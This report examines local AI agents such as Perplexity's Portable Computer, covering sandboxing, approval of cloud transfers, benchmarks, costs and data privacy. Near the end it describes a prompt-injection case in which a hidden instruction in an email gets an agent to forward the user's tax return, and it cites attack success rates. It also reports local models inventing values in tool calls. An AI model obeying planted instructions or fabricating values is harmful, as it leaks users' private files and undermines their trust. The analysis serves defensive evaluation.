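| DGX Spark or another GB10 desktop | Linux | Available since August |
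| PC with an RTX card that has at least 24 GB of memory | Linux | Available since August, according to Nuñez |
| PC with a GeForce RTX or RTX PRO card that has at least 24 GB | Windows | Available since September |
| DGX Station | Not specified | Promised in September; arrival unconfirmed |
| RTX Spark computer | Windows | Probably supported, but not in the September requirements |

The September requirements came out a month before the RTX Spark went on sale. Nvidia plans to announce the OpenShell beta through its RTX Spark account, which suggests that the app runs on these computers. Anyone buying a laptop for this purpose should still check that it is supported, because the published rule refers to a graphics card's own memory, and the RTX Spark shares its memory with the processor.

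The oldest common card that qualifies is the GeForce RTX 3090, which has 24 GB of memory and so less room for context than a DGX Spark. A 4-bit file of a 27-billion-parameter model takes up about 17 GB in practice, which leaves at most 7 GB. To fit 100,000 tokens into that space, the model can store at most 0.07 megabytes of keys and values per token, about a quarter of the amount in the earlier example of a 64-layer model. Some recent designs store that little, and the software can also compress the keys and values. Otherwise, the agent has to summarise its work well before it reaches the limit that Perplexity found.

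### What OpenShell support changes

Portable Computer already had a sandbox when Nvidia announced OpenShell support for it in December. From August, the agent ran its tools within limits that the operating system enforced. If the sandbox is unavailable, the harness disables itself instead of running the tools unprotected. By contrast, open-source harnesses often run commands with all of the user's permissions by default. Perplexity told SiliconANGLE that the sandbox also keeps the model out of parts of the system it doesn't need and blocks unauthorised network connections.

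The main thing OpenShell could add is a policy that the owner can read and change. The Tom's Guide reporter wanted more detail about what the original sandbox permits. With the Linux version's controls, a user might let the agent read email but not send it, if the Gmail tool runs inside the sandbox and contacts Google directly. A company could also impose one policy on all its machines.

Very little information is available about how much of this the Windows beta offers, and Delgado doesn't list its features. It is unclear whether Perplexity's users can edit the policy, whether OpenShell will be on by default, and whether it will replace the August sandbox or enclose it.

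What OpenShell can block also depends on how much of the app runs inside it. If Perplexity puts only the tools in the sandbox and leaves the orchestrator outside, OpenShell could stop a script from uploading a file, but the orchestrator's requests to cloud models would bypass it. If the whole agent runs inside, OpenShell would check every connection against its policy, including those to Perplexity's own servers. ServiceNow built Arc on OpenShell from the beginning, so Arc is more likely to run entirely inside it, although Delgado gives no technical details.

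### One request to a cloud model

Every task in Portable Computer starts on the device. If the investor's folder contains a foreign pension statement and the local model can't determine how a tax rule applies to it, the model can request help from a cloud model. In principle, this works like any other tool request. The request might contain a question and the relevant lines of the statement.

Before sending anything, the app checks the text for personal information. Perplexity has described a similar check in more detail for Hybrid Compute, where it is called the Privacy Gate. It is a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, that runs on the Mac. According to Nuñez, it looks for names, addresses, account numbers and secrets such as passwords. The user then decides whether to share what it finds or keep it local. Engadget's *Perplexity's Hybrid Compute splits sensitive tasks between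 cloud and local AI* adds that users can review the files it has flagged before the work begins, in case it missed one. Portable Computer may use a different classifier or show users less of the material.

The user then approves or refuses the transfer. If the user approves, the text goes to a cloud model. That model can't open files on the device, for example to check a figure in the next statement, so it works only from the text it received. The harness adds the cloud model's text answer to the local model's context, and the local model uses it to finish the summary.

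This limits both what leaves the machine and what the stronger model can contribute. The local model still makes the plan, selects the relevant lines and interprets the answer. If it leaves out the line that states the type of pension, the cloud model may correctly answer a question about a different type. The local model also has to detect when it needs the cloud model. If it misinterprets the tax rule with high confidence, it doesn't call the cloud model, and the user never gets a request to approve.

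A check for personal information can miss confidential information that isn't personal. For example, a question about whether a company may buy its only competitor in a certain town contains no name or account number, but it could reveal a secret takeover to anyone who knows the industry. The user would have to notice the risk when the request for approval appears.

### The dispute over approval prompts

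The consultants Aman Mahapatra and Justin Greis objected that an approval prompt isn't enough for companies, which need a firm way to forbid transfers to the cloud. Perplexity replied that escalation to the cloud is off until someone enables it and that each approval covers only one transfer.

This approach suits a person working with their own files, because nothing goes to a cloud model by default and allowing one transfer doesn't allow others. OpenShell's approvals for new network addresses are looser, because they don't expire after one use.

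It does much less for a company. The objection is about who decides, and Perplexity's design leaves the decision to the employee. A law firm may have promised a client that no outside provider will receive its documents. One lawyer with a deadline can break that promise by enabling escalation and approving a single request. The prospect of better output makes this tempting. Jon Staff, who is in charge of Perplexity's Mac products, told Engadget that output from a fully frontier system is almost always better. Asking separately for each transfer gives the employee more chances to refuse, but someone who sees the same question many times a day may stop reading it.

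A strict control would let an administrator switch escalation off for everyone, without letting employees switch it back on. A week after the launch of Portable Computer, Perplexity moved some way towards this in a different product, Hybrid Compute, which lets administrators set one sensitivity policy for the whole organisation and inspect a record of what leaves each device. The law firm could learn about a transfer from the record, but only after it happened. The policy might prevent some transfers, depending on whether the classifier recognises the material and how strictly the policy treats what it finds. Neither feature is the same as a ban on escalation, which would make little sense in Hybrid Compute because a cloud model directs the work.

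The available sources show no administrator control over escalation in Portable Computer as of early December. Perplexity may have added one to its enterprise plans without much publicity, so a company should ask it before deciding. The company could also block the cloud service in its own firewall, but this could break web search or subscription checks if the app uses the same addresses for them.

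OpenShell might eventually settle the dispute. If the entire agent runs inside the sandbox and the company controls the policy, an administrator can block calls to the cloud models by leaving their addresses off the list, even if an employee approves the calls in the app. This depends on the same unknown details of the beta, and on Perplexity sending escalations to a separate address or path that a rule can identify.

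### ServiceNow's Arc and automatic routing

Arc is a desktop agent from ServiceNow, which sells to companies. Like Portable Computer, it can use both small and large models, but it relies on Nvidia's open-source Switchyard library to choose a model for each step of a task. In its August description of Switchyard, Nvidia lists accuracy, speed and cost as the criteria. For example, Switchyard can send a support ticket to a small, cheap model for sorting and a hard diagnosis to a large one.

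Nvidia, which sells hardware for running smaller models, reports that in its own benchmarks Switchyard kept task completion at the level of frontier models for about a third of the cost of using Claude Opus 4.8 alone. By a rough calculation, if all steps were the same size and the small model cost a tenth as much as the large one, the router would have to give the small model about 74 per cent of the steps to reach that cost. The saving therefore depends on most steps being easy and on the router identifying the ones that are not. A company with harder work could save much less.

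Nvidia's three criteria are accuracy, speed and cost, not confidentiality. A router that optimises only for these will send a confidential contract to a cloud model if that model handles contracts best, though a developer could presumably add a rule that keeps certain documents on a local model. A small model isn't necessarily local either, because many small models also run in data centres. Delgado's post doesn't specify where Arc's models run.

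Portable Computer asks the user to decide on each transfer, which is slow but keeps a person responsible for the decision. Automatic routing is more practical for a company with thousands of employees, who would otherwise face constant prompts, but it needs a strict network policy underneath it. Since ServiceNow built Arc on OpenShell, its customers may be able to use the sandbox to block all cloud models and let Switchyard choose among the remaining models. That would meet Mahapatra and Greis's demand better than any prompt, provided the customer, not ServiceNow, writes the policy.

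### Nvidia's interest in Perplexity

Nvidia has commercial reasons to promote Portable Computer. The software requires Nvidia hardware, and Perplexity is one of the companies developing the Nemotron 4 models with Nvidia.

Nvidia may also have a financial connection to Perplexity. The Information's *Nvidia Discusses Perplexity Investment at $30 Billion-Plus Valuation* reported in August that Nvidia was discussing investing in a multibillion-dollar funding round that would value Perplexity at more than $30 billion, over 50 per cent above its previous valuation. Nvidia had earlier considered licensing Perplexity's technology or hiring some of its staff, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia In Talks To Invest In Perplexity At $30 Billion+ Valuation*. The same article puts Perplexity's annualised revenue at over $750 million, so the valuation would be up to about 40 times revenue.

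The reports appeared just before the launch of Portable Computer, and the available sources don't show whether the talks led to an investment. Even without one, Nvidia gains from every customer who buys a DGX Spark or a large graphics card to run Perplexity's agent. Nvidia's statements about how well the agent works on that hardware are therefore a seller's claims, like Perplexity's own.

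## How well local agents work and what they cost

A local agent has no per-token fees, which Delgado cites as a benefit of DGX Spark clusters. But the owner pays for the machine in advance and usually gets a weaker model than the cloud offers. Whether a local agent saves money depends on how many jobs it finishes and how much work it takes to fix its mistakes.

### One model in three harnesses

When Perplexity released Portable Computer in August, it published test results in the paper *A Local-First Agent for Private and Cost-Effective Knowledge Work*. The main test is the company's own Local Knowledge Work Bench, which has 53 tasks in deep research, financial analysis and document creation. Perplexity ran one model, Qwen 3.8 27B, on the tasks in its own harness and in two open-source ones, Pi and Hermes. The scores below are percentages, as reported by TechSpot.

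| Test | Perplexity's harness | Pi | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Knowledge Work Bench | 82.6 | 77.6 | 74.0 |
| BrowseComp | 66.7 | 50.2 | 43.9 |
| ParseBench-100 | 65.1 | 13.9 | 34.6 |

Keeping the model fixed is a good way to test a harness, because any real difference in the scores then comes from the instructions, the tools and how the harness manages a long context. The comparison doesn't measure what a user loses by giving up a cloud model, because none of the three harnesses used one.

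Perplexity's harness led Pi by five percentage points, which is fewer than three of the 53 tasks, so the lead could easily be luck. If the two harnesses were equally good and differed on only three tasks, one of them would win all three a quarter of the time. Each score is also uncertain by about 10 points in either direction if every task is graded pass or fail. But 82.6 per cent of 53 is 43.8 tasks, so Perplexity must have given partial credit or averaged several runs. Either would narrow the range somewhat, though 53 tasks are still a small sample of office work.

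PPLX 27B, the version of Qwen that Perplexity trained in its own harness, scored 85.4 per cent. Its gain over the ordinary Qwen in the same harness equals about one and a half tasks, and it used 30 per cent more tokens (678,000 against 520,000), though TechSpot doesn't specify whether these counts are per task. GMagazine, in an article reposted from MarkTechPost, wrongly compares the 85.4 per cent with Pi's 77.6 per cent "on the same model". Pi was running the ordinary Qwen, so that larger gap reflects both the harness and the extra training.

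Another problem is that Perplexity designed both the tasks and the harness. Even without meaning to cheat, a team tends to write tasks of the kind it has been building for. Outsiders could check this if they had the tasks. GMagazine reports that Perplexity plans to release them, but the available sources don't show that it had done so by early December. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Mingbird*, released much more for their own harness for small open models. They published the code, both sets of tasks, the scoring program and a table of 288 results. For their additional experiments, they also released the transcript and working files of each run, so readers can check exactly how the agent failed.

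The BrowseComp result is stronger evidence. On this public benchmark, which tests whether agents can find facts that are hard to find on the web, Perplexity's harness led Pi by 16.5 points. Even with only 100 questions, chance would rarely produce a gap that wide. According to GMagazine, the harness also took 51 per cent less time than Pi and used 70 per cent fewer tokens, which matters on a machine that generates text slowly. However, Perplexity is a search company, and neither report states whether all three harnesses used the same search engine. If they didn't, better search results may explain part of the lead.

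ParseBench-100 tests how well an agent understands the visual layout of documents. Pi scored 13.9 per cent, probably more because it lacks tools than because it is poorly designed, since it is a coding agent and was not built to read scanned forms.

### What help from a cloud model adds

Terminal-Bench 2.1 tests how well an agent can do jobs such as repairing a program or setting up a server by typing commands. Perplexity used it to compare a local model, a cloud model, and a combination in which the local model does the work and consults Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 when it gets stuck.

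| Set-up | Tasks solved | Cloud cost per run | Cloud cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local model alone | 59.6% | almost nothing | almost nothing |
| Local model with a cloud adviser | 73.0% | about $0.415 | about $0.57 |
| Claude Opus 5 alone | 82.4% | about $0.65 | about $0.79 |

The first three columns come from GMagazine's report, and the last is the cost of a run divided by the share of runs that succeed. Advice closes nearly 60 per cent of the gap between the local model and Opus. But a run with an adviser still costs almost two-thirds as much as giving Opus the whole job, presumably because the local model asks often or sends a lot of context with each question.

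For some work, it would be better to let the local model try every task and send only its failures to Opus. Out of 100 tasks, about 40 would go to Opus, at a cost of $26, or a little over 30 cents for each task solved by either model. The total solved should be at least as high as with Opus alone, because Opus would still attempt every task the local model failed. However, the user has to know which runs failed. A programmer can tell from a good set of automated tests, but someone who asked for a market report may not learn of a mistake until a client points it out.

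It is a little unclear which version of the local model produced these scores. GMagazine describes the Qwen model in Portable Computer as a 3-bit version with a 17.4 GB download. At 3 bits each, 27 billion weights would take up only about 10 GB, so much of the file must be weights stored at higher precision or something else. If Perplexity ran its tests on a less compressed model than the one it ships, users may get slightly worse results.

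Since August, Anthropic has released Claude Opus 5.5 and, on 9 November, Claude Fable 5.2. OpenAI has released GPT-6.2 Astra, and Google has released Gemini 4 Neon. The available sources don't include Terminal-Bench 2.1 scores for these cloud models, but the gap to the best cloud model is probably wider than 23 points by now. Perplexity doesn't dispute that frontier models do better, but Jon Staff also told Engadget that some users don't need the best model and may care more about privacy and cost.

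The gap appears to grow as tasks get harder. Terminal-Bench-Science, a harder test from the team behind Terminal-Bench, has 70 tasks taken from scientists' own research. Claude Opus 5 solved 30 per cent of them, while the open models GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 solved 8.1 and 7.1 per cent. GLM 5.3 is far too large for a single DGX Spark, and a 27-billion-parameter model would presumably do even worse.

### How many tasks repay the machine

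A DGX Spark with 128 GB of memory costs $6,995, while using Opus 5 alone costs $0.79 per solved task. An owner who works entirely locally saves that $0.79 each time the agent succeeds, so the machine pays for itself after about 8,900 solved tasks. Because the local model succeeds 59.6 per cent of the time, this takes roughly 14,900 attempts. An owner who uses the cloud adviser saves only $0.22 per solved task and needs about 31,700 solved tasks, or 43,500 attempts, to recover the purchase price.

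If the owner gives the agent 20 tasks every working day, or 5,000 a year, the machine pays for itself in three years if all the work is local, and in almost nine years with the adviser. The second period is longer than most people keep a computer. Geerling also points out, in *Dell's version of the DGX Spark fixes pain points*, that Nvidia guarantees updates to the machine's operating system for only two years, and he wouldn't count on support for more than a few.

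If a task needs 10,000 generated tokens, which is only a guess at a typical figure, a DGX Spark takes about 15 minutes at the 11 tokens per second that StorageReview measured for this model. The 14,900 attempts would then take five months of continuous running, and the 43,500 would take fifteen months. Drafting could shorten these times considerably, while long prompts would lengthen them. One machine can therefore do enough work to break even, but only if it is in use most of the time.

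Most personal machines stand idle at night, at weekends and whenever their owner is in a meeting, while a cloud service charges nothing for those hours. TechRadar, summing up early reviews of the DGX Spark, concluded that a buyer needs to be "all in on AI" to justify one. Buying one makes more financial sense for a team that shares it or for someone with a backlog of work that can run overnight, such as summarising ten years of contracts.

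**Electricity** hardly changes the result. If the machine draws 200 watts while working and a kilowatt-hour costs 20 cents, a 15-minute run uses about one cent of electricity. Leaving the machine on all year at an idle draw of 40 watts would cost another $70. On a laptop, battery life matters more than the electricity bill. *AgentStop* (2026), a study of agents on consumer devices, proposes a supervisor program that saves energy by ending runs early when success looks unlikely, and tests the idea on web questions and coding in a terminal. About 40 per cent of local runs fail on Terminal-Bench, so a reliable supervisor could save a lot of waiting as well as power.

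The subscription costs more than the electricity. Portable Computer requires at least a Pro plan, which comes to $240 a year if the plan costs $20 a month. Someone who runs 5,000 tasks a year entirely locally saves about $2,350 in cloud fees, and the subscription offsets about a tenth of that. With the adviser, the saving is only about $800, and the subscription offsets nearly a third. People who would subscribe to Perplexity anyway, or who use a free harness such as Pi, can leave this cost out.

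Cloud prices can also fall after the owner has bought the machine. Franzen (2026), in *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, reports that Anthropic cut the price of its top models by 20 per cent from one version to the next, to $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A cut of the same size for Opus would raise the number of solved tasks needed to repay the machine by a quarter, to about 11,000 for purely local work and 40,000 with the adviser. The price of the machine has risen since Perplexity published its figures, when Nvidia was asking $4,699. At that price, about 21,000 solved tasks would have repaid it even with the adviser.

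Kampman (2026), in *Nvidia introduces 64GB DGX Spark to throw local AI fans a lifeline*, describes the cheaper $4,999 version as identical apart from its memory. A 27-billion-parameter model fits comfortably in 64 GB, and the lower price reduces the break-even points to about 6,300 and 22,700 solved tasks. But Perplexity's August requirements, which predate this version, called for 128 GB, so a buyer should first check whether 64 GB is now supported. A person who already owns a gaming computer with a 24 GB graphics card needs no new hardware and saves money from the first task.

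Eight DGX Sparks cost $55,960, enough to pay for about 86,000 runs of Opus 5. A cluster is hard to justify as a way to save on fees unless many people use it.

### What failures cost

All these sums include only the token cost of a failed task, which makes the local model look better than it is. Compared with Opus, the purely local set-up saves $65 per 100 tasks but fails about 23 more of them. The saving disappears if each extra failure costs the user more than $2.85. At $40 an hour, that is just over four minutes of the user's time, which is short for noticing that a task went wrong, finding out why and redoing it. With the adviser, the limit is $2.50 per extra failure, or a little under four minutes.

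The time a user spends on each failure matters more than the price of the machine, and it explains why experienced users disagree about local agents. A developer whose tests catch every bad change spends seconds on a failure, while an accountant who has to reread 60 statements to find one wrong figure spends an hour. This fits OpenFaaS's experience that larger models are slower but need less supervision.

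Small local models sometimes make up values that an agent's tool request must contain, such as a date, a file name or an account number. *System 1 agents* (2026) reports invented values in 5.5 to 19.7 per cent of local language models' tool calls. When a user's request lacked a value the tool required, some models invented it in as many as 62.1 per cent of cases. For instance, a model asked to book a meeting with a colleague may choose a time instead of asking for one. The mistake is hard to spot because the tool then runs normally and returns no error.

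A longer job is more likely to contain one of these errors. If 5.5 per cent of calls contain an invented value and the errors are independent, a job with 20 calls has a 68 per cent chance of containing at least one invented value. Some of these values will be harmless, and a model may correct others when it reads the result.

The remedy in *System 1 agents* is to stop the model from writing free text. The program lists tools, arguments and values drawn from the request and the tool's own description, and a decision model picks from the list and assigns a probability to each choice. The agent can still pick the wrong date, but only one that appears in the request or the tool's description. The two best versions matched or beat every local language model in the study, mainly because they chose the right tool more often and declined requests they couldn't meet. This is encouraging for the idea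 behind Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Decision, though the study didn't test that model. The method suits calls to fixed tools, but not tasks that require free text, such as drafting a report.

### Giving the cloud model the plan

In Portable Computer, the local model directs the work and consults a cloud model. Researchers at Stanford University have had good results with the roles reversed. *From Minions to OpenJarvis* (Saad-Falcon and Narayan, 2026) traces their work to two reasons small models fail on long documents: the text is too long for them and the instructions have too many steps. Their protocol, MinionS, removes both problems. A cloud model splits the question into small subtasks, such as "find the annual fee on this page". The local model runs many of these subtasks in parallel, each on a short piece of the document, and the cloud model combines the answers.

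On benchmarks with questions about financial reports, research papers and other long texts, MinionS reached 97.9 per cent of the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o at 5.7 times lower cost. Minion, a simpler variant in which a single local model exchanges messages with the cloud model, reached 87.9 per cent of GPT-4o's accuracy at 30.4 times lower cost.

Perplexity's adviser set-up reaches 89 per cent of Opus 5's success rate, about the same share as Minion, but it saves much less money, cutting the cost by only 36 per cent. This is probably because the tasks differ. A long document can be split into pages that a model reads separately, but each command in a terminal depends on what the last one did, so the local model has to describe the whole situation each time it requests help. The Stanford comparison also uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024 that today's cloud models far surpass, so matching it is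 no longer very impressive.

*Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?* (2026) examines a different split for agents that use apps. The cloud model writes a complete program for the user's request, and the program runs on the user's device. This works until a step requires interpreting what the program finds, such as deciding whether an email is a complaint. At those points, the program calls a small local model. On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday app tasks, this raised the success rate by 2.2 to 14.9 percentage points in all six combinations of model and test set. It closed much of the gap with a cloud agent that reads every result itself.

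OpenJarvis, the Stanford group's latest project, is an open-source kit for personal agents that uses the cloud model before the work starts. The kit consists of the model, the program that runs it, the reasoning loop, the tools and memory, and a part that improves the others. A strong cloud model reads records of the local agent's past runs, looks for groups of similar failures and proposes changes, perhaps to a prompt or to the choice of tools. The system tests each change on examples it has set aside and adopts only those that make nothing worse. The agent then runs without the cloud, so the user pays for the stronger model once instead of at every difficult step. This would considerably improve the break-even calculation for anyone who repeats the same kind of work. Saad-Falcon and Narayan don't give a score for how far this closes the gap.

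### Jobs that suit a local agent

The same researchers ran more than a million single-question chat and reasoning queries through over 20 local models to find out how much everyday use they could handle. For 88.7 per cent of the queries, at least one model answered correctly, but reaching that figure in practice would require always picking the right model for the question. The best single model answered 71.3 per cent correctly in 2025, up from 23.2 per cent in 2023. A router that sends easy questions to local models and hard ones to the cloud cut energy, computing and cost by 60 to 80 per cent compared with using the cloud for everything.

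However, answering a single question is the easiest case. Saad-Falcon and Narayan consider chat and simple retrieval nearly solved on local hardware, but think cloud models still have the advantage in coding and web browser tasks.

Organisations and individuals who use local models describe much the same limits. United Nations University runs a system that finds passages in its documents and gives them to a model to answer staff questions. It considers local models capable enough for the routine knowledge work that makes up most of an organisation's queries, but when many people ask at once, requests queue on the single server and answers slow down. *I Made an Obsidian Plugin* describes how an Oxford researcher who often travels to conferences set up a local agent inside a note-taking program to have one that works offline, and it calls local models finally usable for coding, reasoning and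 tools. These are enthusiasts' judgements about real work rather than measurements.

Many jobs also don't need the extra ability of the best cloud model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, a review of Anthropic's strongest public model, finds Fable 5.2 no better than the cheaper Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends it for tasks that are hard, complex or long. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, a benchmark of specialist work such as chip design and trading, likewise write that many tasks don't justify Fable 5.2's price. Both compare cloud models with each other, though, and even Opus 5.5 is far stronger than anything that fits on a laptop. The best model's work also still needs checking. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none of them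 met the standard the group expects of an employee.

A local agent is therefore a reasonable choice for work that is frequent, easy to check and not urgent, such as sorting mail, pulling dates and amounts out of a folder of contracts, summarising a large archive overnight or making small code changes with good tests. It is a poor choice for a long programming job without tests or a research report that nobody will verify, because an afternoon spent fixing mistakes can outweigh the savings on fees. Tax documents fall somewhere in between. Finding fees, as the agent did in Perplexity's demonstration, is fairly easy, but an invented figure in a tax return is expensive, so the owner would do well to compare every amount with the original.

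## Does running AI locally keep data private?

Some owners will accept a weaker agent in exchange for privacy. Sellers of local AI argue that running the model on the user's own computer keeps the user's data private. They reason that the computer doesn't need to send prompts to a model provider, and that a provider can't keep, read, lose to hackers or hand to a court anything it never received.

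Running an AI model locally keeps data private from the model provider. The data stays private from everyone else only if nothing else on the machine sends it out.

The first premise holds for any app that really runs its model locally. Model weights can't open a network connection, so running Alibaba's Qwen on a DGX Spark doesn't by itself send anything to Alibaba. Any traffic comes from the harness and the other programs around the model.

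### ChatGPT conversations in court

A copyright case is the best-documented support for the second premise. The New York Times and other publishers accuse OpenAI of training its models on their articles without permission, and they want to search users' conversations for copied passages. Duane Morris' *New York Federal Court’s OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* describes a preservation order that a federal court in New York issued in May 2025. According to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), the order applied to consumer chats and to most content sent through the API, which other companies' software uses to reach OpenAI's models. OpenAI normally erases a deleted chat within 30 days, but the order required it to keep deleted chats indefinitely.

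OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025. In October, OpenAI was still storing some data from April to September, which only a small legal and security team could access. The company said it would not give this data to the publishers or the court "at this time".

The publishers did obtain an order for a random sample of 20 million older conversations, from December 2022 to November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). These chats predate the preservation order, so OpenAI presumably still had most of them because their users had never deleted them. OpenAI offered to search for the conversations that involved the publishers and hand over only those. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that the magistrate judge refused, and that in January 2026 a district judge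 upheld the refusal and rejected OpenAI's privacy objection.

*Discoverability of AI Data* (Susskind, 2026) describes the two safeguards the court relied on. OpenAI had to anonymise the logs, and a protective order limited how the parties could use them. These safeguards reduce the harm, but a chat without names may still identify its writer if it mentions a rare illness, a profession and a small town.

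In March the magistrate judge told OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). In July the publishers asked the court to punish OpenAI for deleting logs and for concealing that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. They also allege that before they sued, OpenAI had built a database of about 78 million anonymised conversations for internal use, according to a Ukrainian news report, *OpenAI приховував докази в судовому процесі щодо авторських прав ChatGPT* (Сизов, 2026). If so, users could not have learned from the deletion policy alone how much OpenAI kept. In early November the main dispute was still awaiting summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against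 New York Times* (Rijo, 2026).

In another lawsuit, two users alleged in September that OpenAI let outside companies review millions of conversations without consent, according to Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats*.

None of these events was a theft by hackers, although OpenAI calls itself "one of the most targeted organizations in the world". The events all involve one provider, and much of the information about them comes from the parties to the lawsuits. Still, a court could issue a similar order to any provider that stores conversations. A chat held entirely on someone's DGX Spark could not have been among the 20 million chats.

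### Contracts that limit what a provider keeps

The best argument for the cloud is that a provider can agree by contract to store little or no data. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI’s Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that cared about privacy would not collect as much data as OpenAI does. The terms OpenAI described in June 2025 vary considerably between its services.

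| OpenAI service | What OpenAI normally keeps | Under the 2025 preservation order? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Chats until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Team, later renamed Business | Chats each user chooses to keep; others up to 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | Chats for as long as the customer's administrators choose; deleted ones up to 30 days | No |
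| API | Logs for 30 days; other storage depends on the customer's settings | Yes |
| API with zero data retention | Nothing | No |

In every row except the last, OpenAI may keep data longer if the law requires it. The court clarified at a hearing that the preservation order didn't apply to enterprise customers, but another court might decide differently. Customers with zero data retention were safer because OpenAI had no stored prompts or answers to preserve.

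Running AI locally adds less privacy for a company that already has a zero-retention contract with its provider. The provider still receives the text and could read it while processing it, so the company has to trust a promise it can't easily check. OpenAI offers zero retention to business customers of its API but not to ordinary ChatGPT subscribers, who gain more privacy from running a model locally.

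Other providers set their own terms. When Portable Computer sends a step to a cloud model, the text may pass through both Perplexity and the company that operates the model. A law firm would need to know how long each company keeps the text, and whether Perplexity's contract with the model's operator allows zero retention.

### How much a cloud helper receives

An agent that works locally and occasionally asks a cloud model for help falls between the two. In *AgBench*, Han, Saikumar and two colleagues (2026) measured how much private information such an agent gives away. They ran 60 tasks on two personal machines, a PC with an RTX 5090 card and a small computer with AMD's Strix Halo chip. The local model was Qwen3.8 27B, which Portable Computer also offers, and the cloud model was DeepSeek V4 Flash. The researchers marked 527 sensitive items in the task files, such as passwords and personal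 records, then checked whether any of them appeared in what the cloud model received. These are the results with one task running at a time.

| Who did the work | Tasks completed, of 60 | Sensitive items that reached the cloud model |
|---|---|---|
| Local model only | 31–35 | 0% |
| Local model in charge, with cloud advice | 44 | 13–22% |
| Cloud model in charge, with a local helper | 39 | 67–71% |
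| Cloud model only | 47–50 | 76% |

With advice from a cloud model, the local model completed 9 to 13 more tasks and revealed about 70 to 115 of the sensitive items. Putting the cloud model in charge removed most of the privacy benefit, because it needed the files and the helper's reports to decide what to do next. Perplexity's Hybrid Compute also has a cloud model in charge, so its privacy depends heavily on how well the classifier on the Mac finds private material.

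The agents in the test consulted the cloud model without asking for approval. Portable Computer asks each time, so an attentive user could lower the 13 to 22 per cent. Failed tasks can also lower the percentage. When eight tasks ran at once on the RTX 5090, the local model with cloud advice revealed nothing, but 43 of its 60 tasks failed because they ran out of room for context, some before they had shared anything.

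Requests to a cloud model often contain more information than it needs. An agent looking for a dentist may include the user's exact address, insurance number and last three appointments, when a neighbourhood would be enough to find clinics. *PrivScope* (Seeam, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that runs on the user's device. It divides the outgoing request into pieces, holds back account details and anything else the cloud model doesn't need, and makes the rest less specific. Once the cloud model returns a list of clinics, the local model uses the full address and calendar to pick one.

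In 100 simulated medical bookings, the filter cut leakage of data from the user's stored profile from 17.7 per cent to zero. It also reduced an attacker's success at re-identification from 64.3 to 23.1 per cent. This is a good result for a filter that adds only a few seconds, but nearly a quarter of the attacks still worked, and the developers tested their own design on only one kind of task. A filter that only removes names would do worse, removing some details the task needs and missing others that could identify the user. For example, it could delete the bakery's name from a cake order but leave in an unusual combination of symptoms.

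Another approach is to avoid sending file contents to the cloud. In the design tested in *Should SLMs be in the Driver's Seat?*, a cloud model writes a program that runs on the user's device, and the cloud model receives only the user's request and any error messages. Of 2,917 error messages, 12 (0.4 per cent) contained text from the user's messages, notes or files. The paper still calls for a guarantee against such leaks, since one error message could include the whole text of a private note.

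### What leaves the machine for three users

Whether the third premise is true depends on how a person uses the agent. The table compares working offline on tax files, connecting an email account and letting the agent search the web.

| User | What leaves in normal use | Who receives it | What else could leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline, with tax files | Nothing while offline; possibly crash reports and account checks later | The app's maker | Files that a backup program uploads after reconnection |
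| With an email account | Mailbox searches, drafts and sent messages | The email provider and the recipients | Any file the agent can read, if a planted instruction works |
| With web search | Queries and requests for pages | Search company, websites and, in part, the network operator | Facts from private documents, as part of the queries |

The second and third users also send out any steps they approve for a cloud model.

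A user can download the model, disconnect the computer and ask the agent to add up a year of tax deductions. Nothing can leave over the network while the computer is disconnected. Running AI locally protects privacy best in this case, and does so completely if the machine never goes online again. But most people do reconnect, and Portable Computer needs a subscription that the app may have to check online from time to time.

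Once the computer is back online, the app may send telemetry, which is information about how the software is running. Anthropic, for example, documents that one of its apps sends crash reports, error details and performance timings from companies' computers by default, but never prompts or answers. A company can switch this off, but then has to collect the logs itself when it needs help. This telemetry is fairly harmless, and anyone planning to use Portable Computer for tax work should look for an equally specific list from Perplexity. Ordinary backup software may be a bigger problem. If the agent saves its summary in a folder that syncs with an online drive, the summary goes to the cloud without the agent sending anything.

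The user's email provider already stores the mailbox, so connecting a local agent to it can't make old messages private from that company, but it does save the user from sharing them with a second one. The provider also learns some new things, such as what the agent searches for. If the agent writes a draft through the connector, the draft and any figures it includes from a tax file may be on the provider's servers before the user has decided to send it. According to SiliconANGLE, Portable Computer asks permission before it sends data to external tools and doesn't let those tools open files on the device.

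The more serious problem is prompt injection, because anyone who knows the user's email address can send text that the model will read. If a hidden instruction in an email gets the agent to forward the latest tax return, the file leaves through the user's own email account, without involving any AI company. A local model is as exposed to this attack as one in a data centre.

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (2026) reports that planted instructions affected GPT-4 in 24 per cent of cases in one benchmark, or 47 per cent with a stronger attack. Newer models may resist better. The paper also cites a study of 12 proposed defences by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, in which attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them.

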